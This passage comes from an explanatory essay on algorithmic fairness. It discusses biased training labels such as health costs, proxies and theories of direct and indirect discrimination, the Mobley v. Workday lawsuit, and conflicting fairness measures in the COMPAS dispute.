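Leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data altogether often made little difference. Only the income and X-ray gaps grew by a statistically significant amount. Reversing labels was usually far more harmful, but its effect on predictions of employment and reoffending was small.

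Proxies seem to explain the exceptions. Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict each person's group from the other features. Given one person from each group, it could tell them apart over 90% of the time in the income and X-ray data, but less than 70% of the time in the other two datasets. After they removed the strongest proxies from the income data, reversing labels widened the gap less. Similarly, if the postcode is removed in the hiring example, the supervisors' bias against Bs still lowers scores, but it lowers them for able As as well.

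In six of eight comparisons where 20% of the favourable labels were wrong, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap than including it. Only one of those six differences was larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the evidence is weak. But the hiring example shows how this could happen. If the company had records only of As, able people would score 0.9, and a model that ignored unfamiliar postcodes would give able Bs 0.9 too, but adding records of Bs would teach it the supervisors' prejudice.

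These experiments are good evidence that more data about a group does not correct for biased labels. They are weaker evidence that missing data is harmless, because the patterns in these data sets may happen to be similar across groups. The experiments also measured only the added bias. The original reoffending records, for example, may already reflect biased policing, in which case the test data would contain the same bias.

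### Health costs as a measure of need

A well-known case of a biased label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers there run programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because these programmes are expensive, hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm of this type in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

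Outside researchers usually see only what such a tool produces. This team also had its input data, the label and data on the patients' later health. Their main sample came from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medication and costs, but did not use race.

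Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider whether their patients would benefit.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure. To estimate how many places Black patients lost as a result, the researchers simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

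The reason was the label the algorithm was trained to predict, which was a patient's costs in the coming year. It predicted these well for both groups. Among patients with a median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker to have the same expected costs. The researchers wrote that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

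All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference in spending. The researchers suggest that poorer patients may find it harder to travel or to take time off work. Some Black patients may trust doctors less, and some doctors may treat them differently. The researchers cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients with a Black doctor accepted more of the preventive care they were offered. The study could not measure how much each cause contributes, but all of them affect the label and, through it, the score.

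To test the label directly, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients, again without using race as an input. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of patients who are Black |
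|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what it was trained to find, but the differences were modest, so a buyer could have defended any of the three as reasonably accurate. Yet the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was almost twice as high with one model as with another.

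The doctors who made the final decisions could in principle have corrected the biased scores, but they mostly did not. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Among patients with similar scores, enrolling at random would have made the figure 18.3%, and enrolling those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The researchers told the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then changed only the label, to one that combined predicted health with predicted costs. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They did not need to add race to the model or use a special method to make it fair.

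### What later work adds

Changing the label may not be the only remedy. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues re-examined the case using a synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer's team had released. They kept future costs as the label but changed the features. One model used all the available features, including past costs and demographic details, while the other used only current health. They compared both models' predictions with whether each patient had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

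The model without past costs found more of these patients, and more Black patients, however many places the programme had. Past costs help predict future costs partly because they reflect who gets care. Without them, the model had to rely on illness. Leaving them out is useful for a hospital that has only a cost label, though someone still has to know enough about health care to decide which features to leave out.

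A developer can also compare labels before collecting a full data set. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for this and tests it on 1,024 of these patients, about 3% of the data, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. The paper reports that this sample was enough to identify the least biased label.

But the better label may still be biased. A count of chronic conditions includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, a study of payments in the American public insurance scheme for older people, warns that if doctors underdiagnose minorities, estimates based on diagnoses will understate the disparities. If Black patients in the hospital study had more undiagnosed illnesses than white patients, the difference in health was larger than the researchers' count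 suggested, and a model trained on diagnoses would still underestimate Black patients' needs. The blood tests in that study partly protect against this because they measure how severe a disease is, but results exist only for patients for whom someone ordered a test.

### Who decides what the score should measure

People make a moral judgement when they choose the label, because the label determines what the score should predict. They make another when they set the cut-off, because they are deciding which mistakes are worth risking. Training the model does not involve a decision about what anyone deserves. Two people who run the same linear regression on the same data get the same weights, whatever their moral views.

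Berendt, much like Scantamburlo and colleagues, places the bias in how people use an algorithm. A model that classifies women as earning less than men may only describe a biased world, and becomes biased when an employer uses it to set women's pay. But a company that sells a model for choosing patients decides what the choice should depend on before any hospital uses it.

Obermeyer and colleagues call that decision reasonable for the health algorithm, because the programmes are partly meant to save money, and patients who will cost the most might benefit the most. Someone who thinks the programmes' only purpose is to save money could say that the score treated Black and White patients correctly, since equal scores meant equal costs. The reply that places should go to the sickest patients is a claim about what the programmes are for. The figures show how much the two purposes differ in their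 effects on Black patients, but not which purpose is right.

The hiring company faces the same choice. It could say it wants employees its supervisors will rate highly, and that 0.6 is the correct score for an able B. Like the restaurant owner's forecast of takings, that score is accurate only because other people are prejudiced. The company should surely select for ability instead, but it could not have learned this from its records.

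Several organisations may share these decisions, and each can leave them to the others. The manufacturer of the health algorithm chose the label, while the hospital decided who would qualify and what the doctors would see. According to Omar's *Unabashed Bias*, the manufacturer responded to the study by emphasising that the algorithm was accurate for its original purpose and calling on hospitals and health systems to make sure that underserved patients got effective care. A hospital can do that only if it knows that the "risk score" measures the risk of high costs, and the manufacturer is in the best position to tell it.

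## Direct and indirect discrimination when a model uses proxies

The company that scored applicants by their test results and postcodes turned away 500 able Bs, although its model had no record of who was a B. Under the generic definition, the company discriminated against them only if it disadvantaged them *because of* their group. Philosophers take "because of" to mean either someone's reasons or the causes of the outcome, and a model can discriminate only in the causal sense.

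### Reasons and causes

On the *motivational* reading, someone disadvantages a person because of a trait if they think the person has it and treat this as a reason for the disadvantage. Sangiuliano explains that the trait need not be the main reason. A manager who fires a woman because he expects women her age to take leave after having children discriminates against her, even if he cares mostly about keeping the workplace fully staffed. He also need not look down on women, and could fire her for being a woman while believing that women are morally superior to men. The trait can also be someone else's, as when an employer commits racial discrimination by firing a white worker for having a Black spouse.

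On this reading a model cannot discriminate by itself:

1. To discriminate is to count someone's trait as a reason for disadvantaging them.
2. Only something that has reasons can count a trait as one.
3. A hiring model multiplies features by weights and adds up the results, and has no reasons for doing so.
4. So a hiring model does not discriminate, whatever its formula contains.

The conclusion applies even to the formula that subtracts half a point from every woman's score. An employer who knows about the deduction and welcomes it does discriminate. But suppose a developer left the applicants' sex in the data by oversight, the trainer gave being female a negative weight, and nobody read the formula. On the motivational reading, nobody would have discriminated against the women who lost jobs as a result, which is hard to accept because the rule explicitly marks them down for their sex.

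The reading has a similar difficulty with people. A manager may sincerely reject stereotypes about women and still rate women lower because of an association he is unaware of. Eidelson replies that an unconscious thought can be among a person's motivating reasons. This reply may resolve the difficulty for the manager, but it does not apply to the formula because a formula has no unconscious thoughts.

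On the *explanatory* reading, the trait only has to be part of the causal explanation of the disadvantage. That explanation can involve a conscious dislike, an unconscious association or a weight in a formula, so a model can be discriminatory in the way a company policy can. We call a policy of firing women discriminatory even though a policy has no motives. This doesn't make the model blameworthy, since blame still belongs to people who could have acted differently.

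### The but-for test

The usual way to find out whether a trait caused a disadvantage is the *but-for test*, which uses Gardner's comparison of a person with herself. The trait caused the disadvantage if she would not have suffered it had she lacked the trait and everything else been the same.

Thomsen uses a test of this kind in *Stealing Bread and Sleeping Beneath Bridges* to compare two men who each buy a factory. One fires all the women and replaces them with men. The other fires half of the workers by drawing lots, and the lots happen to fall on all the women. With four women and four men, the chance of this is 1 in 70, so the women would have good reason to be suspicious. But each woman would still have been fired if she had been a man, because the same lot would have been drawn. So even a total disparity between men and women is not enough to show discrimination.

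The test gives the wrong answer when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose a manager fires a woman for being a woman, but a more senior manager would have fired her anyway because she sold trade secrets. She would have lost her job even if she had been a man, yet the first manager seems to have discriminated against her. Similarly, in software, the formula's half-point deduction might put an applicant below the cut-off while a separate check rejects her for not having a driving licence. We can partly repair the test by applying it to each step instead of the final outcome. The applicant would have passed the scoring step if she had been a man. This works when the steps are separate and recorded, but it is harder to apply to a manager who had two reasons in mind at once.

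The explanatory reading also seems to count too many causes. If a landlord turns away a tenant because of the tenant's religion, and the tenant learned that religion from his parents, who learned it from theirs, then the grandparents' teaching also helps explain the refusal. Eidelson thinks it would be strange to say that the landlord discriminated because of what the grandparents taught.

In 2025 the philosopher Lily Hu raised the more fundamental problem that the test may assume the answer it is supposed to give. Sangiuliano illustrates it with a manager who fires a woman because she rejects his sexual advances. To apply the test, we imagine that she is a man. But the manager is attracted to this employee and is attracted only to women, and we can't keep both facts fixed. If he is still attracted to the employee, he makes the same advances to the man and fires him too, so the test implies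 that her sex made no difference. If he is still attracted only to women, he leaves the man alone, and the test implies that he fired her because of her sex.

To choose between these imagined cases, we have to know whether disadvantaging someone because of sexual attraction to them counts as disadvantaging them because of their sex, which is what we were supposed to learn from the test.

American lawyers have had the same difficulty. Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman quote an argument made to the US Supreme Court about an employer with two workers, a man and a woman, who have each just married a man called Bill. The employer fires the man and gives the woman a few days off to celebrate. If we change only the worker's sex and keep the spouse the same, the outcome changes, so the firing depends on sex. The Court used this kind of reasoning when it ruled for gay and transgender employees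 in 2020. But an employer could instead keep the same-sex marriage fixed, and say that he would also have fired a woman who married a woman.

The postcode case has the same structure. An able B scores 0.6 and the cut-off is 0.7. If she were an A living at the same address, she would still score 0.6 and the company would still reject her. If she were an A living where As live, she would score 0.9 and get the job. We cannot decide which comparison to use by calculating the scores.

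Hu's *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena*, a draft book chapter, is about the "very popular approach" of equating the causal effects of race with discriminatory effects. Hu's argument seems right as an objection to *defining* discrimination by the test, but the test is still useful as evidence once we have decided which facts to keep fixed. That decision is easy for the half-point deduction. For the postcodes, we first have to decide whether living where Bs live is part of being a B.

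### The height rule

Thomsen describes a third factory owner, who installs new assembly belts that only people at least 175 cm tall can use, and fires everyone shorter. If men average 180 cm and women 165 cm, with a typical spread of heights around each average, about 92% of the women and 24% of the men lose their jobs. If the factory employs equal numbers of men and women, women make up nearly four-fifths of those he fires. In a factory with 15 women, there is about a 30% chance that he fires them all.

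The owner who fires the women commits *direct* discrimination, in which the decision-maker represents the trait itself and uses it as a ground for the decision. The height rule is a standard example of *indirect* discrimination, in which a rule that does not mention a trait disadvantages people with that trait more than people without it. On the explanatory reading, both can be discrimination because of sex, but only the direct case is explained partly by a representation of the employees as women. On the motivational reading, the height rule discriminates against short people but not against women.

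On most accounts, a rule is indirect discrimination only if it also lacks an adequate justification. Suppose a fire service has the same height rule because shorter people can't do the work safely. Some philosophers say the rule is not indirect discrimination, and others say it is justified indirect discrimination. Both groups could still agree about whether the fire service may keep the rule.

It is also unclear who the victims are. Under a minimum height rule, a tall woman keeps her job and a short man loses his. If indirect discrimination wrongs women as a group, the tall woman may have a complaint even though the rule did not harm her. If it wrongs only the people it disadvantages, the short man has lost as much as a short woman, but he can't say that the rule disadvantages men more than women.

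Intent does not distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. The formula with the forgotten sex column discriminates directly because it uses sex as a ground, although nobody meant it to. The manager with the unconscious association also discriminates directly without intending to. Indirect discrimination can be deliberate, as when an owner who wants to get rid of women chooses a height rule because he knows it will exclude them, and tells everyone that it is about the belts.

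Sangiuliano counts this as intentional indirect discrimination. One could object that the owner's thoughts about women help explain why they lost their jobs, which would make it direct. Both descriptions seem to fit: "indirect" describes the rule, which refers only to height, and "direct" describes the owner's decision to adopt it, which rests on sex. Someone who examines a model sees only the rule, so they may be unable to tell whether the company chose a feature for its usefulness or for its effect on a group.

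### Proxies that match a group exactly

Now suppose that every woman is shorter than 175 cm and every man is taller. The height rule then removes exactly the people a ban on women would remove. Height is a *perfect proxy* for sex, as postcodes are for group in the hiring example.

In a 2025 article, Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that using a perfect proxy is "non-direct" discrimination, which is neither direct nor indirect. It doesn't seem direct, because nothing in the rule represents anyone as a woman, but the rule works just as if something did, so it doesn't seem indirect either.

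The new category describes the case well, but its boundary seems oddly placed. Suppose five of the 500 able Bs move to streets where As live. The company's model now selects those five and still rejects the other 495. The postcode is no longer a perfect proxy, so the case should now count as indirect discrimination, although almost nothing has changed for Bs. It may be better to say that using a proxy can resemble using the trait explicitly to a greater or lesser degree.

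We also can't tell why a feature is in the rule from how closely it matches a group. The belts require tall workers, and would do so even if women were taller than men. The postcode has a weight in the model only because supervisors underrated Bs.

### What makes a feature a proxy

Height and postcode can both match a group perfectly, but it seems natural to say that only the company with the postcodes uses its feature as a stand-in for the group. Johnson discusses this difference in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025). Developers already know how to measure whether a feature correlates with race or sex. The hard problem is to say what it means for a program with only innocent-looking features to decide *on the basis of* race or sex.

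According to Johnson, whether a feature is a proxy for a trait depends on whether discrimination against the group with that trait explains why the program selects the people it does. Johnson does not require that somebody intend the feature to stand in for the trait, because a trainer can find and exploit a feature that nobody thought about. Correlation with the trait is also not enough for Johnson, because nearly every feature correlates with some group.

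The article's subtitle, "proxies aren't intentional; they're intentional", uses "intentional" in two senses. A proxy is intentional in the philosopher's sense of being *about* something, as a word is about what it names, but it need not be intentional in the everyday sense of deliberate. Johnson thinks a program can discriminate by proxy in this way, or can come to represent the protected trait itself, and then it does what an openly discriminatory rule does.

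This gives the right result for the postcodes and the factory, because the supervisors' prejudice explains the weight on the postcode and the design of the belts explains the height rule. It also explains why checking for correlations can't settle whether a company discriminates.

It is hard to say how far back the explanation may go. In the redlining example, past discrimination in lending explains the grandchildren's lower scores, so their repayment record might count as a proxy for race. If any past discrimination is enough, a great many features will be proxies, including grades, savings and health. If only discrimination in the model's own data counts, the bank's model does not use a proxy, although its customers are worse off because of their grandparents' race. The example of the landlord's tenant raised a similar question about how many earlier causes to include.

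### What "race" refers to

In *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* (2024), Hu starts with the question of what race is. People usually treat race as one fact about a person that causes others, such as where they live, what school they went to and how the police treat them. On this view, we can ask whether a model uses race or only some of its effects.

Hu rejects this picture and defends a "thick" version of *constructivism*, the view that societies create races by how they treat people. On this version, many of the supposed effects of race are part of what race is. Living under segregation is part of what it is to be black in a segregated city, where being black is not a biological fact that causes someone to live in a certain district. A model that gives people lower scores because of these living conditions can therefore be acting on race itself, even though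 it has no column for race.

If Hu is right, imagining an able B as an A with the same address changes her label but keeps much of what made her a B, so we haven't really imagined her as an A. The appropriate comparison would be the one in which she scores 0.9 and gets the job.

This may make it hard to distinguish racial discrimination from discrimination against the poor. Suppose a white family lives in a mainly black district, and a bank denies them a loan because of their postcode. They have lost the loan because of a feature that, on Hu's view, may be part of race, even though the bank has not mistaken them for a black family. A constructivist can reply that the district has a low score because of how people have treated its black residents, and that this treatment also harms the white family. That description seems fair, but it means someone has to study the district's history before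 they can say what the model is doing, and the answer could differ for the same feature in another city.

### Whether indirect discrimination is a separate wrong

The height rule and the postcode both disadvantage people, though no one bears them ill will. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a separate wrong, the same wrong as direct discrimination, or not discrimination at all.

Hellman thinks direct discrimination is wrong because it demeans people, and indirect discrimination is a separate wrong because it *compounds injustice*. Suppose a school system discriminated against squares, and an employer now rejects Sam, a square, for his poor schooling. The employer did not cause the injustice, but uses its result as a reason to disadvantage Sam further. Sangiuliano reports Hellman's view that the employer becomes implicated in the injustice and amplifies it.

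This explains why the history of a proxy matters. It also makes indirect discrimination asymmetrical, because a rule can compound an injustice only against a group that has already suffered one. A rule that happened to exclude more men than women would not count as indirect discrimination unless it compounded earlier discrimination against men.

Eidelson doubts that past discrimination is what matters. In *Patterned Equality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), he distinguishes the complaint that a model compounds a past wrong from the complaint that it helps keep a group at the bottom of society. He thinks the second complaint matters for the groups that are worst off today, whether or not earlier discrimination put them there.

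Two applicants might have equally poor schooling, one because officials withheld money from her group's schools and the other because a flood destroyed every school in his region. An employer who rejects both compounds an injustice only in her case. But if people from the flooded region are now just as poor and excluded, his complaint is not obviously weaker. Hellman could answer that we have a special reason not to take part in other people's wrongdoing, and a flood is not wrongdoing. Many people do feel they have such a reason, for instance not to buy stolen goods. But a surgeon may surely refuse to perform a dangerous operation on a patient whose heart was damaged by unjust working conditions, so the reason can't always be very strong.

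Moreau thinks direct and indirect discrimination can be wrong in the same way. On her account, someone who adopts a rule that unjustifiably disadvantages a group is typically negligent, because they have failed to give that group's interests the same importance as their own or other people's. Like Eidelson's account of disrespect, this applies better to a company that never tested its screening tool than to one that tested it carefully. A law against indirect discrimination would protect applicants to both companies.

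Accounts that focus on harm can also treat direct and indirect discrimination alike, since a penalty for career gaps can keep women out of work as effectively as an employer's dislike of them. Cossette-Lefebvre finds neither the compounding argument nor the negligence argument fully convincing. He proposes that either negligence or structural disadvantage can be enough by itself.

On the *deflationary* view, so-called indirect discrimination isn't discrimination. Eidelson argues that if unequal effects were enough to make an act discriminatory, far too much would count as discrimination. A government that fails to increase funding for middle schools leaves disadvantaged children worse off than others, but few people would say it has discriminated against them. He also argues that grouping indirect discrimination with direct discrimination hides what is central to discrimination, which is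 holding a trait against someone in one's own thinking.

A deflationist can still support laws against rules like the height requirement. Employers control access to work, so making them avoid such rules is one way to reduce inequality between groups. Some philosophers add that calling these rules "discrimination" is useful because people take the word seriously and will be more willing to obey the law.

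The school funding example is a weaker objection if indirect discrimination requires a specific rule that lacks a good justification, because many budget decisions involve no such rule and are well justified. But the deflationary view does point to a difference between direct and indirect discrimination that the shared name hides. An employer who discriminates because he hates women should stop, whereas correcting a model that penalises career gaps requires someone to decide how much an employer should give up to make work more accessible, and well-meaning people can disagree about that.

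### The law in the United States and Europe

The law has to classify cases that philosophers can leave open. American law calls direct discrimination *disparate treatment* and indirect discrimination *disparate impact*. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) sets out the European definitions, which are similar under the European Convention on Human Rights and EU law.

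| | United States (employment) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The employer intended to discriminate. Knowing that a rule would harm a group is not enough. | Someone treats a person less favourably on a protected ground. Apart from age, the law allows this only in a few listed situations. |
| Indirect | A specific practice causes a significant disparity, and the employer can't show that it is job-related and necessary. | A rule that seems neutral puts a group at a particular disadvantage, and is not a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. |

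Neither system requires intent for indirect discrimination, so a company can't defend itself by saying that it didn't give the model each person's group. In the hiring example, the company would also struggle to justify using the postcode, because the model identifies able applicants at least as well without it.

Such a case is hard to prove, however. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that when a bank's website refuses someone a loan, that person sees only the refusal. A woman who is refused can't tell how many other women the bank refused, and the bank may not have checked.

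In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the employment laws, then moved to close its pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Workers can still sue, though without much help from the government, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment statute in 1991 and a president cannot repeal a statute. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes the result as a "fractured legal landscape".

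### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case about hiring software relies on disparate impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) dismissed the plaintiff's claim of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to exclude anyone. Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims continue. A judge assumes at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the software discriminates.

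Lin also rejected the argument that Workday only sells software and so falls outside the law. An employer's agent can be liable, and she held that this applies whether the agent screens applicants with people or with a program. Distinguishing the two, she wrote, "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". A company that sells spreadsheets is not an agent, even if an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove all applicants over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

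She tested Workday's position with an imaginary seller whose tool removes everyone who attended a historically Black college. The seller knows this, but the employers who use the tool do not. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. If the seller could not be liable either, nobody would be. The motivational reading leaves a similar gap when nobody has read the formula, and adding the seller as a possible discriminator closes that gap only if the seller knew what the formula did.

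Proxies have become more important as the case has gone on. In March 2026, Lin dismissed a disability claim from a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because nothing in the complaint suggested how the software could detect either condition (Bussing, *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). The plaintiffs then added that such tools can pick up "proxy indicators" of illness, including gaps in someone's employment history (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Nadia lost her interview because of the same feature. In June, Lin allowed the claim to proceed, but she decided only that the plaintiffs were entitled to add these allegations, not that gaps are a proxy for disability (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

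Workday says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Even if this is true, it is a stronger defence against a claim of direct discrimination than against one of disparate impact, because a qualification can also be a proxy for a protected trait.

The March ruling also confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims about age. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite. In the latest ruling, reported in early July 2026, Lin refused Workday's request to appeal immediately because an appeal at this point would not bring the case closer to an end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports a ruling against the plaintiffs, which held that Workday need not hand over the results of its own tests for bias because lawyer-client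 confidentiality covers them.

More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up this group and not to let the other claims proceed on behalf of potentially millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused their rejections. Workday also says that applicants describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

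That comparison is a rough but-for test, with the software as the suspected cause. It would count against the plaintiffs if similar applicants did equally well with and without the software. But most job applications fail at any employer, so rejections from both employers that use the software and employers that don't reveal little about whether it made rejection more likely for older, Black or disabled applicants. To find that out, someone would have to compare the rejection rates. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

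## What fairness measures can and cannot show

To find out whether Workday's software made rejection more likely for older applicants, someone would have to compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants. But an older applicant may care more about how often the software rejects older people who could do the job. An employer may want to know whether a high score is equally good evidence that an applicant can do the job, whether the applicant is old or young.

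Computer scientists have turned such comparisons into *fairness measures*, each requiring some statistic about a model to be the same in every group. The philosopher Brian Hedden lists eleven in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), but most are variants of equal selection rates, equal error rates or calibration.

### Equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration

The formulas below follow *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *A* is a person's group, and *Y* is the true outcome, which is 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *Ŷ* is the model's yes-or-no prediction, and *S* is its score. P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) is the share of people in group *a* for whom the model predicts the event.

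A model has *equal selection rates* if it picks out the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=b)$$

The company that interviewed 400 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women fails this test. The test reflects the idea that groups should receive a benefit in proportion to how many of their members apply. Someone who accepts this idea presumably thinks either that the groups don't differ in what matters for the decision, or that they differ only because of an injustice that should not count against them.

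*Equal error rates* concern people with the same true outcome:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a, Y=y) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=b, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

The *false positive rate* is the share of people the model wrongly flags among those for whom the event doesn't happen (*y* = 0). The *false negative rate* is the share it misses among those for whom the event does happen (*y* = 1). *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) connects these rates with the principle that people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated alike. On this view, a model unfairly favours one group if it is more likely to misjudge people from another group who would behave in the same way.

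*Calibration* starts from the score instead:

$$P(Y=1 \mid A=a, S=s) = P(Y=1 \mid A=b, S=s) \quad \text{for every score } s$$

Hedden's version adds that the chance must equal the score, so that in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 have the outcome. For a yes-or-no prediction, the nearest equivalent is an equal *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of positive predictions that come true. The idea is that a score should be equally good evidence about everyone. Elzayn and Goldin point out that if a 0.7 meant an 80% chance for men and a 60% chance for women, anyone who cared about the outcome would have an incentive to treat men and women with the same score differently.

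Sam and the employer who rejected him had a similar disagreement. Her estimates were calibrated, but his complaint was closer to one about error rates.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, on records from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS uses answers to a questionnaire with no question about race. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compares the tool's predictions with what defendants did in the following two years. In the table, a medium or high score counts as a prediction that the defendant will reoffend.

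| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, relied on figures like those in the last row, which show that a prediction of reoffending was about equally reliable for both groups. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company, later renamed equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias.

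Hellman notes in *Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2025 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that ProPublica and Northpointe could both appeal to the principle that like cases should be treated alike. ProPublica considered two people alike if they behaved the same way afterwards, while Northpointe considered them alike if they had the same score.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's data set contained too many reoffenders, and that correcting this lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates. The false positive rate, for example, is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so the extra reoffenders don't affect it. The correction therefore doesn't undermine ProPublica's main complaint.

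### Why the two sides could not both be satisfied

Northpointe could not have satisfied ProPublica just by adjusting its scores. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that any three of the base rate, the predictive value and the two error rates determine the fourth.

Take a group of *n* people with a base rate of *p*. Of these, *np* reoffend, and the model correctly flags *np*(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every PPV people it flags correctly, it flags 1 − PPV wrongly, so the number of false positives is *np*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the *n*(1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

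$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Suppose a model labels 1,000 defendants from each of two towns. Half of the Easton defendants reoffend, and a fifth of the Weston defendants do. The model has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both towns.

| | Easton | Weston |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
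| Reoffend, labelled low risk | 100 | 40 |
| Don't reoffend, labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| Don't reoffend, labelled low risk | 400 | 760 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A defendant from Easton who does not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk label as one from Weston, although the label is equally reliable in both towns and the model finds the same share of reoffenders in each. The selection rates also differ, at 50% in Easton and 20% in Weston.

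The court could require a false positive rate of 5% in Easton as well. If it also kept high-risk labels 80% reliable there, the identity implies a false negative rate of 80%. The model would find only 100 of Easton's 500 reoffenders, but still find 160 of Weston's 200. Error rates would then be equal across the two towns for people who don't reoffend, but unequal for people who do.

The conflict disappears only when the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores, and adds that a model can nearly satisfy all the conditions only if the data are close to one of these cases. The Broward County data were not close to either. ProPublica's figures imply that about 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, at least according to the uncorrected records.

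Elzayn and Goldin have since worked out how much conflict there must be. They consider scores that are correct on average for the population as a whole, and measure both how far a model departs from calibration within groups and how far the average scores of people with the same outcome differ between groups, which they call imbalance. With suitable weights, the two add up to a fixed "total unfairness budget":

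$$\text{miscalibration} + \text{imbalance} = \text{MSE} \times \big[P(G=1 \mid Y=1) - P(G=1 \mid Y=0)\big]$$

MSE is the model's average squared error, and the term in brackets is the difference between one group's share of the people who have the outcome and its share of those who don't. Suppose everyone with a high-risk label scores 0.8, while low-risk defendants score 0.2 in Easton and 0.05 in Weston. The average squared error is then 0.115. Easton has 71% of the reoffenders and 38% of the others, so the total is 0.115 × 0.33, or about 0.038. The scores are calibrated, so all of this total is imbalance. Defendants who don't reoffend have an average score of 0.32 in Easton and 0.09 in Weston.

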